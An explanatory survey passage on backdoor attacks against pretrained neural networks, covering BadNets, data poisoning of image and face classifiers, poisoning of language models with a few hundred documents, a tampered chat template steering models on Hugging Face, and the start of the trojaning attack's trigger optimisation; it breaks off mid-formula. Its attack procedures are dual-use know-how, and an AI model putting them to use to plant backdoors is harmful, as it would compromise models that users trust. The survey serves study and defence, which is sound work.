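# Backdoor attacks on pretrained neural networks: from poisoned training data to edited weights

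## What a backdoor in a pretrained model is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network misbehave whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. On other inputs, the network works as its users expect. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph or a word in a sentence. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses both the trigger and what the network does when it appears. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack to deep learning with the example of a street-sign classifier that works well except that it labels stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs.

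Most people who use neural networks either download a pretrained model, which another party has trained and shared, or pay someone else to do the training. They get a file of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers how the model will behave on an untested input.

### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs 0.5 and 1, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 has a sum of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the activation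 0. The bias therefore acts as a threshold, and if it is low enough, the neuron's activation is 0 on all but a few inputs.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer *i* computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_i is the list of activations, w_i is the table of weights, b_i is the list of biases and φ is a function such as ReLU. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into labels. Its last layer gives each label a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability.

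Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. The filters in these layers are small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the grid, so each filter detects one pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour.

Training means finding good weights and biases. It requires labeled examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight and bias. Gradient descent uses these slopes to move the weights and biases a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

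Suppose the neuron above, with its activation of 0.5, feeds the "stop sign" logit through a weight of 2 and the "speed limit" logit through a weight of 0. The logits are 1 and 0, and softmax gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.731. If the picture shows a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is (0.731 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.134, so raising that weight lowers the loss. One step with a learning rate (the multiplier on the slope) of 1 raises the weight to 2.134 and the probability to 0.744, and lowers the loss to 0.296. Real training repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once.

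Gradient descent doesn't distinguish legitimate examples from malicious ones, so a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" moves the weights just as any other example does. The size of the change also depends on the neuron's activation, which is the factor 0.5 in the slope. If the activation had been 0, the slope would have been 0 and the weight would not have moved.

### Why people use other people's models

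Cost is the main reason. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training a convolutional network could take weeks on many processors, and that two days before a big conference deadline that year, the price of a 16-processor machine in Amazon's cloud had reached its maximum of $144 an hour. The cost of training the largest models has since grown much faster than most budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that computation for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

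So people share pretrained models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public site for models and datasets, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Users had built more than 113,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. About half of all downloads are of just 200 models, but Hugging Face also describes a growing number of individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute the big developers' models. A user may well be running a copy that came from a stranger rather than from the original developer.

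Most of these users do some further training. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on the user's own, usually much smaller, dataset. Transfer learning reuses a model for a related task, often with new labels. In the common method that Gu and colleagues describe, the user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains only the fully connected layers at the end, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before. For example, to turn a classifier for three classes of American road sign into one for five classes of Swedish sign, the user widens the last layer from three outputs to five and trains the fully connected layers from scratch. Because the convolutional layers don't change, anything an attacker hid in them remains.

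Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it can still leave a backdoor intact because the user's data almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in training directly penalizes the backdoor's behavior. If a neuron fires only when the trigger is present, its activation and gradients are zero on every example without the trigger, and plain gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The backdoor isn't guaranteed to survive, though. Weights elsewhere on the path from trigger to output may change, and many training setups also shrink every weight slightly at each step.

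### The formal definition

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give a compact definition for images. Let x be an ordinary image, D the trigger pattern and m a mask, a grid of the same size as the image that holds a 1 where the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The triggered input is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mD,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set of 28-by-28-pixel images, Hong and colleagues used square triggers of 4 by 4 pixels in the lower right corner. That mask has 16 ones among 784 entries, about 2% of the picture.

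The attacker picks a target label t and wants the model f to satisfy f(x′) = t for every input x, where x′ is x with the trigger added. The attacker also wants f(x) to be correct on ordinary inputs.

- Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs for which f(x) is the correct label.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which f(x′) = t.

Comparisons between papers depend on whether the second measurement includes images that already belong to the target class. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) excludes them, because a model that labels a triggered 0 as "0" may simply be classifying it correctly. Hong and colleagues state no such exclusion in their definition. If these images are included and there are ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10%. The difference hardly matters when success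 rates are near 100%, but it does when a defence has lowered the rate.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, add a third quantity. They write the task of an attacker who works through poisoned data as minimising

R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p.

R_s is the error rate on clean examples, and R_b is the rate at which triggered examples fail to get the attacker's label. R_p is the share of triggered examples that a person or a program would recognise as malicious. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the attacker cares about R_b and R_p. BadNets is the case λ₂ = 0, in which the attacker makes no effort to hide the trigger. Much of the later work on invisible triggers amounts to raising λ₂.

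The mask formula does not apply to text, which has no equivalent of painting over a pixel, but the other definitions still hold. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the trigger is a feature, such as a specific word, that the attacker can insert into any input for the task, and the two measurements are the same. For a model that writes free text, the attacker aims for a kind of behaviour rather than a single label, so success is harder to score.

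### Why a validation set cannot reveal it

In Gu and colleagues' definition, the user tests the model on a validation set, labelled examples that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy there reaches some threshold. An example with invented counts shows why this check fails.

Suppose the task is reading digits, the target label is 0, the accuracy threshold is 98%, and the validation set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit. A clean model gets 9,900 right, and a backdoored model gets 9,895 right. Both pass, and the gap of five images is too small to reveal the backdoor, because the score of a 99% accurate model varies by about ten images between random samples of this size. If the trigger is then stamped on the 9,000 images that are not zeros, the clean model labels 9 of them as 0, while the backdoored model labels 8,910 of them as 0, an attack success rate of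 99%. The user never runs this second test because they don't know what the trigger is.

A larger validation set does not help, because a million clean images would measure the clean accuracy very precisely but would still include no triggered ones. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to succeed. Even if the user knew that it was a 4-by-4 patch of black and white pixels in one corner, there would be 65,536 patterns to try, and with 256 shades of grey the number of patterns has 39 digits. A pattern close to the trigger may also set off a backdoor, which shortens the search, but the user also has to guess the position, the size and the target.

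*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates between 97% and 100% for backdoors taught through data poisoning, in which the attacker places examples in the training data. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. By contrast, plain label flipping, in which the attacker only gives training examples wrong labels, visibly reduced ordinary performance in the same study. The models tested included random forests and linear support vector machines, which are much simpler than neural networks, so the weakness comes from learning from examples and is not specific to deep networks. The largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 points, on a harder set of clothing images with a fifth of the training data poisoned. A user who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might notice that loss, but would see only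 a slightly poor model, with no hint of the cause.

### Adversarial examples and malicious code

Backdoors are often confused with two other problems. The older one in deep learning is the adversarial example, an input with small changes, often too small to see, that make a model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker searches for a weak spot in a network nobody has tampered with, so the network's existing flaws determine which changes work. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weak spot and can choose a convenient trigger, such as a yellow sticky note. The distinction is not absolute, since researchers have found single perturbations that act much like triggers, fooling untampered models on many different images. But because a backdoor comes from tampering, retraining the same network without it would remove the backdoor, while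 adversarial examples would come back in some form.

A poisoning backdoor also requires more of the attacker than an adversarial example does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the attacker has to corrupt the training and later get the trigger into the finished model's input. An adversarial example requires only control of the input.

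Malicious code in a model file can also be mistaken for a backdoor. A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and attackers can tamper with either, as Microsoft explained in February 2026 when it released research on finding backdoors. Malware in a model file can run on the user's computer as soon as the file loads, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor is instead a conditional rule in the weights, so it contains no program for these scanners to recognise. By itself it changes only the model's output, so the damage depends on what people or other software do with that output.

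A recent case shows how easily the two can be confused. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The files were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own machine. Some had Windows malware attached after the weights. Others had a doctored chat template, the text pattern that the software wraps around each user message, which steered the model or the agent built on it towards the attacker's ends. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another download source. The template attack does not depend on the weights, and replacing the template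 with a clean one stops it. To a user, though, it looks a lot like a backdoor, because the model produces text that an attacker chose. The scan therefore does not show how many public models have backdoors in their weights.

### Three attackers

What an attacker can do depends on which stage they can access between the raw data and the finished model. Li and colleagues group these capabilities by what the user gets from a third party: a dataset, a training platform or a model. The table follows that order, and the details in its last row come from Hong and colleagues.

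| Attacker | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | The training examples, or only some of them; not the architecture, the loss or the weights | Those examples and, usually, their labels |
| Training provider | The architecture, the training data, the settings and the resulting weights; not the user's private validation set | The data, the training procedure and the weights; not the architecture, which the user specified |
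| Model tamperer | The architecture and every weight of a finished model, plus a few similar examples from public sources; often not the original training data | The weights, directly or through more training |

Papers differ on how much of the dataset the data contributor can alter. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the contributor can alter all of it before releasing it. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, the contributor can alter only a portion, as might happen when a company uses its own trusted code to train on more data than it can check by hand. In BadNets, the attacker is the training provider. Gu and colleagues assumed this attacker could even set the weights by hand, although their experiments relied mainly on poisoned data.

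The model tamperer needs the least cooperation. Hong and colleagues describe three kinds: a training service that alters models after training them, a stranger who edits a public model and uploads it again, and an employee with access to the company's models. All three have white-box access, meaning they can read the weights, whereas an outsider with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs.

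Li and colleagues say that the attacker's powers grow from dataset to platform to model, so that an attack from an earlier position also works from a later one. This is true of someone who trains a model and then publishes it, but less so of someone who edits another person's model, who can no longer poison the original dataset and may never have seen it. The user's powers shrink in the same order. Someone who trains on a suspect dataset can clean the data, change the training or repair the resulting model. Someone who downloads a model can only repair it or filter its inputs, and a customer who uses the model through an online interface cannot repair it.

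The backdoors described so far are what Vassilev and colleagues call integrity attacks, which change what a model outputs. They class attacks that extract restricted information, such as a model's training data, as privacy attacks. Someone who controls a model's weights before a user fine-tunes it can also carry out a privacy attack by preparing the weights to leak the user's data. This is called a privacy backdoor.

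## 2017: BadNets and backdoors taught through poisoned data

Researchers were corrupting training data years before anyone used the method to hide a backdoor in a deep network. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail its users receive. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 1 of 5,000 spam emails scores 0.05. An attacker who sends 100 spam emails, each containing a whole English dictionary, raises that score to 0.83 and similarly raises the scores of thousands of other harmless words. In the experiments, 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter block so much legitimate mail that most users would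 have had no reason to keep it.

Users would notice an attack like that. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower one, in which the attack emails contain only words likely to appear in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A well-informed attacker could keep that message out of the inbox 90% of the time. This is closer to a backdoor because it leaves other mail alone, but the attacker has to predict an email that somebody else will write, whereas a backdoor attacker supplies the trigger.

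Geigel (2013) built a neural network with a trigger and called it a neural network Trojan. He trained the network on a compromised dataset and encoded a malicious program in its weights. When a specific input arrived, modified code around the network interpreted the stored data as the program. The attack delivered malware rather than causing a wrong label, and it required the victim to run the attacker's code as well as the attacker's weights. BadNets needs no modified code because the whole attack is in the weights.

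### What the user checks and what the trainer can do

In BadNets, the user sends a trainer the network architecture and a training set, gets back weights, and checks only their validation accuracy. Gu and colleagues suggest that the user could base the minimum acceptable accuracy on knowledge of the task, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service agreement with the trainer.

The attacker therefore has to pass this test and also make the backdoored network give every triggered input x a label l(x) that differs from the honest network's answer. The attacker chooses the rule l, which can send all triggered inputs to one label, swap two labels, or depend on the input in some other way. An attacker who only wants errors can accept any wrong label.

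Because the user specified the architecture and would notice extra parts, the attacker could not simply add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to replace the answer when the trigger appeared. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network of fixed size could both perform the user's task and respond to the trigger through its weights alone.

Their procedure has four steps:

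1. Pick a share p of the training images at random.
2. Copy those images and add the trigger to each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the original training set and train the network on everything.

In some runs they also had to change the learning rate or the number of examples per training step to bring the training error down, which anyone who controls the training can do.

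The original images stay in the training set, which is a large part of why the procedure works. Suppose the set contains a handwritten 7 labelled "7" and a copy of it with one bright pixel in the corner, labelled "8". The two images differ in only one of their 784 pixels, so a network can fit both labels only by making its answer depend on that pixel. Gradient descent creates this dependence as it lowers the loss on both images, and the attacker doesn't need to know where in the network it will end up.

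### The digit experiment

The first target was a standard MNIST digit classifier with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Trained on clean data, it was 99.5% accurate. Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no unmodified image could set off the backdoor.

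In the single-target attack, triggered images of one digit get the label of another, which is narrower than sending every triggered input to one target label. The researchers trained a network with the single-pixel trigger for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits. On clean images, these networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honest network, so they would all have passed a validation test. The researchers measured the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error is a success for the attacker. The highest was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted labeled as 5s, which is a single image out of the 1,135 images of a 1 in MNIST's standard test set.

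The all-to-all attack is a harder test of a fixed architecture because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the digit. It must raise every triggered digit by one, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. Average error was 0.56% on triggered images. On clean images it was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also varied the share of training images that carried the trigger, testing 10%, 33% and 50%. A larger share raised the error on clean images and lowered it on triggered ones. The attack worked at 10%, which they call a relatively small fraction, though it is about 6,000 of the 60,000 training images. They did not test smaller shares, and a trainer who controls the whole dataset has little reason to poison fewer images.

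They then examined the first convolutional layer of the all-to-all networks. Some filters appeared to have specialised in detecting the trigger, both in the network trained on the single pixel and in the one trained on the pattern. The researchers based this on pictures of the filters' weights and did not delete the filters to see whether the backdoor disappeared. Still, the pictures suggested that a backdoor taught through data can be concentrated in a few identifiable parts of a network.

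### Stickers on street signs

Street signs are a harder case, because a sign can appear in a photograph at any size or angle. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that extracts features from a photograph, proposes regions that might contain a sign, and classifies each region. They trained it on 8,612 photographs of American traffic, with a box around each sign and a label identifying it as a stop, speed limit or warning sign.

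The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. The researchers used each sign's bounding box to scale the sticker, but they could not match the sign's angle because the data did not record it. The targeted attack aimed to make the network classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. All figures in the table are percentages.

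| Network | Clean stop signs | Clean speed limit signs | Clean warning signs | Clean average | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered stop signs. The drops in average accuracy on clean images look harmless, particularly the 0.7-point drop for the yellow square, but the drops in individual classes look more serious. Accuracy on genuine speed limit signs fell by 12 points in the network with the bomb trigger and by 5.4 and 3.6 points in the other two. A user who knew how accurate a network without a backdoor is on each class might have become suspicious, but a user who outsources the training usually has no such network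 for comparison.

A second attack gave every triggered sign a randomly chosen wrong label. The researchers trained a network for each of the three stickers but reported results only for the yellow square, where accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The honest network scored 82.0% on signs with the same sticker, so covering part of the sign explains little of the fall. Guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, so a network that is right only 1.3% of the time has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct label. On clean signs, the backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honest network's.

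Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the backdoor can work outside the dataset, but not how often it would work from a moving car.

This time they found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger, which they attributed partly to the varying sizes and angles. But they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present. The other neurons in the layer behaved the same with or without it.

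### From American to Swedish signs

When a user retrains only the fully connected layers, the neurons in the convolutional layers don't change. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would still work after such retraining by adapting the American network to Swedish signs, as a user might, with only clean images.

The backdoor survived, but it was much weaker than in the American network, where it gave the attacker near-total control. On Swedish signs without the sticker, the resulting network was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that started from an American model with no backdoor. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy was 61.6%, 8.6 points below the other network's 70.2%. The trigger neurons still fired when the sticker appeared.

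Gu and colleagues do not explain in detail why the effect became so diffuse, but the mechanics of training suggest a reason. The new fully connected layers start with random weights. The trigger neurons barely activate on clean Swedish signs, so training hardly changes the weights leading out of them. When a sticker appears, the neurons send strong signals through these nearly random weights, which disturbs the scores of all the labels without favouring one that the attacker chose. The attacker causes more errors but can no longer control which label a stop sign receives.

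If this is right, stronger activations in the trigger neurons should do more damage. Gu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the trigger neurons' input weights and biases by a factor k before the user downloaded the model, then repeating the Swedish retraining. The last column of the table is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Difference |
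|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| BadNet, k = 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| k = 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| k = 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The BadNets abstract reports an average accuracy drop of 25% after retraining. That figure is for k = 20, where triggered accuracy is 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. Without the multiplication, the same comparison gives the 8.6-point drop described above.

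Gu and colleagues say that k = 20 lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their table shows a larger drop. Clean accuracy at k = 20 is 68.3%, which is 6.6 points below the unmodified BadNet and 4.4 points below the clean network. The closest match to the claimed drop is at k = 10, where accuracy is 3.6 points below the unmodified BadNet. The 2019 journal version repeats both the claim and the table. The error does not change the basic result, but it makes the strengthened attack look stealthier than it was. The tables also omit the strengthened networks' performance on American signs, which a careful user might test before adapting the model.

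The steady fall in clean accuracy suggests that the trigger neurons also responded a little to ordinary Swedish signs, and that the multiplication amplified this response too. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by k multiplies its pre-activation sum by k, so an activation of zero stays zero. A neuron that had zero activation on every clean image would therefore not have reduced clean accuracy at any k.

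The multiplication is already a weight edit. The attacker compares average activations with and without the sticker to find the neurons to amplify, then changes the numbers in the finished file directly, without using training examples. The BadNets threat model explicitly allows such edits, since a malicious trainer may set any of the returned parameters by hand. This edit only amplifies a backdoor that poisoned data had already created, whereas later handcrafted backdoors need no poisoned data.

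### How people got their models

A backdoor that survives retraining matters only if people download the model containing it. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pretrained networks for the Caffe software, and found it poorly protected. The collection listed 44 models, according to the 2019 version of the study. A user started from a wiki page, followed a link to a short description on the code-sharing site GitHub, and then followed another link to the weights, which were often on a different server.

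The description was supposed to include a SHA1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which users could recompute to check whether somebody had swapped the file. Of 27 descriptions, 20 had no hash. The hash for Network in Network, a well-known model, did not match its file. That model had 63 stars and 25 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash, but an attacker's swap would have produced the same mismatch.

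Caffe had a download script that checked hashes correctly, but the script failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand. Keras, another popular framework, downloaded weights automatically and was supposed to compare hashes. Gu and colleagues replaced one of the hashes with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway because of a bug, which they reported. An attacker could have exploited these gaps by breaking into a server that hosted the weights, or by replacing a file as it was sent over an unencrypted connection. More simply, an attacker could have edited the zoo's wiki, which was open to anyone, to point to a different model. Checking hashes would not have prevented this, because the attacker could publish a matching hash for the infected file.

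They mainly recommended digital signatures, which tie a file to the party that published it. Standard tools took years to arrive, and in April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released software for signing and verifying models of any size and format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA now signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue to the foundation's specification, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Signatures protect against strangers who tamper with a file, but not against the main attacker in BadNets, a trainer who plants the backdoor before signing.

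### Neural Trojans and the effect of retraining

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, October 2017) describes the same kind of attacker, in this case a vendor who sells a trained network as a finished component, much as chip designers sell circuit blocks. In the paper's example, the vendor trains a face recognition system to mistake a spy's face for an employee's, so the system admits the spy.

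The trigger in their experiment is a whole image rather than a mark added to one. They trained a small network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons on the 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits plus 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts. They gave every printed 4 the same label, chosen by the attacker. They built ten such networks, one for each possible label, and on average 99.2% of new printed 4s got the chosen label. Clean accuracy was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a network without the backdoor. Only nine of the ten networks test the attack, because the chosen label in the other was "4", which is correct.

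Liu and colleagues also tried three defences. One trained a simple classifier for each digit and rejected any image that none of the classifiers accepted. With decision trees as the classifiers, it caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. Another passed every image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder had learned only from handwritten digits, so it distorted printed digits, and 90.2% of them no longer set off the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 2.36 points to 95.41%. This defence works even when the buyer cannot read or change the network's weights.

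The remaining defence was further training on clean data. After retraining on 12,000 handwritten digits, the network gave the attacker's label to only 5.9% of printed 4s, and its clean accuracy fell by about two points. This looks like the opposite of the BadNets result, in which the trigger neurons survived retraining, but two differences probably explain it. First, Liu and colleagues retrained the whole network, while the Swedish user left the convolutional layers unchanged. Second, a printed 4 looks like a handwritten 4 and must activate many of the same neurons, so training on handwritten 4s also makes the network more likely to label printed 4s correctly. A set of clean road signs contains nothing that resembles a yellow sticker. How well a backdoor survives retraining depends on the trigger and on which layers the user retrains, and later attackers exploited both.

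### An attacker who only contributes data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (December 2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues criticised BadNets as unrealistic because it gave the attacker control of both the model and the training data. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor the existing training images, and who can only slip a few labelled examples into the training set. Such an attacker might be an employee on a data collection team.

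The attack targeted a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Without the backdoor, the system was 97.83% accurate. To resemble a real access system, it accepted a match only if the probability was above 0.85.

The attack that needs the least poisoned data uses one particular photograph as the trigger. The attacker makes five copies, changes each pixel by a random amount of at most 5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and labels them with somebody else's name. Chen and colleagues repeated this ten times with different photographs and names. The network identified the photograph and new noisy copies of it as the other person every time, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The attack succeeds so easily because the network only has to memorise one picture.

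A trigger that works on any face requires more examples. Chen and colleagues mixed the trigger into the picture at an adjustable strength α. In terms of the mask formula for triggered images, the new image is

x′ = (1 − αm)x + αmD,

where m marks the trigger's position and D is its pattern. With α = 1 this is the opaque sticker of BadNets. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, which is easy to overlook.

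The attacker can use a stronger trigger in the attack than in the training data, so someone inspecting the data would see only a faint pattern. In one experiment the trigger was random noise covering the whole image, mixed into 115 training pictures at a strength of α = 0.2. When the attacker showed the noise at α = 0.5, 97.4% of faces passed as the target person. The rate was 53.7% at α = 0.2 and 1.8% at α = 0.1.

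Glasses are a more practical trigger than a layer of noise because people can wear them. Blending purple sunglasses faintly into 57 training pictures made the attack work on more than 90% of faces wearing the same sunglasses at full strength. With the same number of pictures, a large black-framed pair reached only 7.25%, and every pair in the study exceeded 90% only with 577 pictures. Chen and colleagues think the results differed because thin frames cover less of the face. In their tests, glasses other than the trigger never set off the backdoor.

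Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is roughly one in 10,000, a thousand times less than the smallest share in BadNets. The difference is partly due to the number of labels. The average person in this dataset has about 470 images, so 57 poisoned images added under one name would make up about a ninth of that person's pictures. If the trigger were visible, anyone who browsed that person's folder would have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

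Real glasses gave mixed results. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, both in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. For each test, the attacker poisoned the training set with photographs of the other four people plus some edited images. With the sunglasses, two of the five people passed as the target in all their photographs after 40 poisoned images, but the other three did not, even after 200. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, everyone passed in at least one of five photographs, which may be enough for an intruder who can try several times.

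Chen and colleagues then tested two ways to detect their own attack. Counting the images per person did not help, because the counts already varied widely in the clean dataset. Removing the 5% of training images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones, because a faint pair of glasses barely changes an image's distance from the average.

Their last defence reversed the setup of the Swedish experiment. The victim started from VGG-Face, a network with 37 cleanly pretrained layers, and trained only a new final layer on the poisoned data. Five copies of one photograph still worked every time. The faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 pictures to reach a 95% success rate, but the random noise needed only 11 to reach 99.9%. Clean lower layers made some triggers harder to teach and others easier, and the victim cannot know which kind the attacker chose.

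These results answer the complaint about BadNets. Gu and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training, but apart from the multiplication by k and some adjusted settings, the attacker only added mislabelled images. Chen and colleagues showed that an outsider could do the same with far fewer images.

In language models too, the number of poisoned examples has since turned out to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot count on more clean data to dilute the poison.

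## 2018: The trojaning attack, which needs no training data

BadNets and data poisoning both depend on influencing a model's training. Companies that publish a trained model usually keep its training data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed that someone who downloads such a model can still plant a backdoor in it. In their example, an attacker downloads a self-driving network, changes it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands at the roadside, and republishes it. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the company's training or test data.

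Several papers in this field have a first author named Liu, which causes some confusion. Yingqi Liu led this work, and Yuntao Liu led *Neural Trojans* in 2017. Researchers cite both this paper and *Fine-Pruning*, which describes a defence against backdoors, as "Liu et al. 2018".

### Why simple further training fails

Liu and colleagues first tried the obvious approach of further training VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people, on stamped pictures from a different public set of faces. They used incremental learning, which adds new abilities to a network through small weight changes so that it keeps its old ones.

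The backdoor worked on 99% of stamped faces from the added dataset, but on only 36% of stamped pictures of people VGG-Face had already been trained to recognize. The network responded strongly to those people's faces, and the small weight changes could not override that response. Clean accuracy on the original data fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%.

The attacker therefore needs a trigger with a much stronger effect inside the network, and examples of the people the network was trained to recognize. The final attack computes both from the network, then retrains part of it.

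### Fitting the trigger to a neuron

The attacker begins with a mask, which fixes the trigger's shape and position. One of the masks in the paper is the outline of the Apple logo. The attacker also picks one or a few neurons in an inner layer and a high target value for each. The colours of the pixels inside the mask are still open, and the attacker chooses them to minimise

cost = (tv₁ − f₁(x))² + (tv₂ − f₂(x))² + …,

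where f₁(x) is the first chosen neuron's activation on the image x and tv₁ is its target value. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone. At each step the attacker computes the slope of the cost for every pixel, sets the slopes outside the mask to zero, and moves the remaining pixels a little in the direction that lowers the cost. Everything outside the mask stays at zero, so the trigger takes shape on an empty background.

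Suppose a neuron's activation is 2p₁ − p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are two trigger pixels that both start at 0.5. The activation starts at 0.5. If the target is 2, the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25, and its slopes are −6 for p₁ and +3 for p₂. A step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.35, which raises the activation to 1.25 and lowers the squared error to 0.56.

In the paper's face-recognition example, the plain logo gives the chosen neuron a value of 0.1. The attacker sets a target of 100. After the maximum number of steps, the logo has become a colourful pattern that gives the neuron a value of only 10, but this hundredfold increase is enough for the attack.

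Some neurons hardly respond however long the attacker adjusts the pixels. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons have weak connections to the neighbouring layers, so they choose the neuron t with the largest total connection to the layer before it:

argmax over t of Σⱼ |W(j,t)|,

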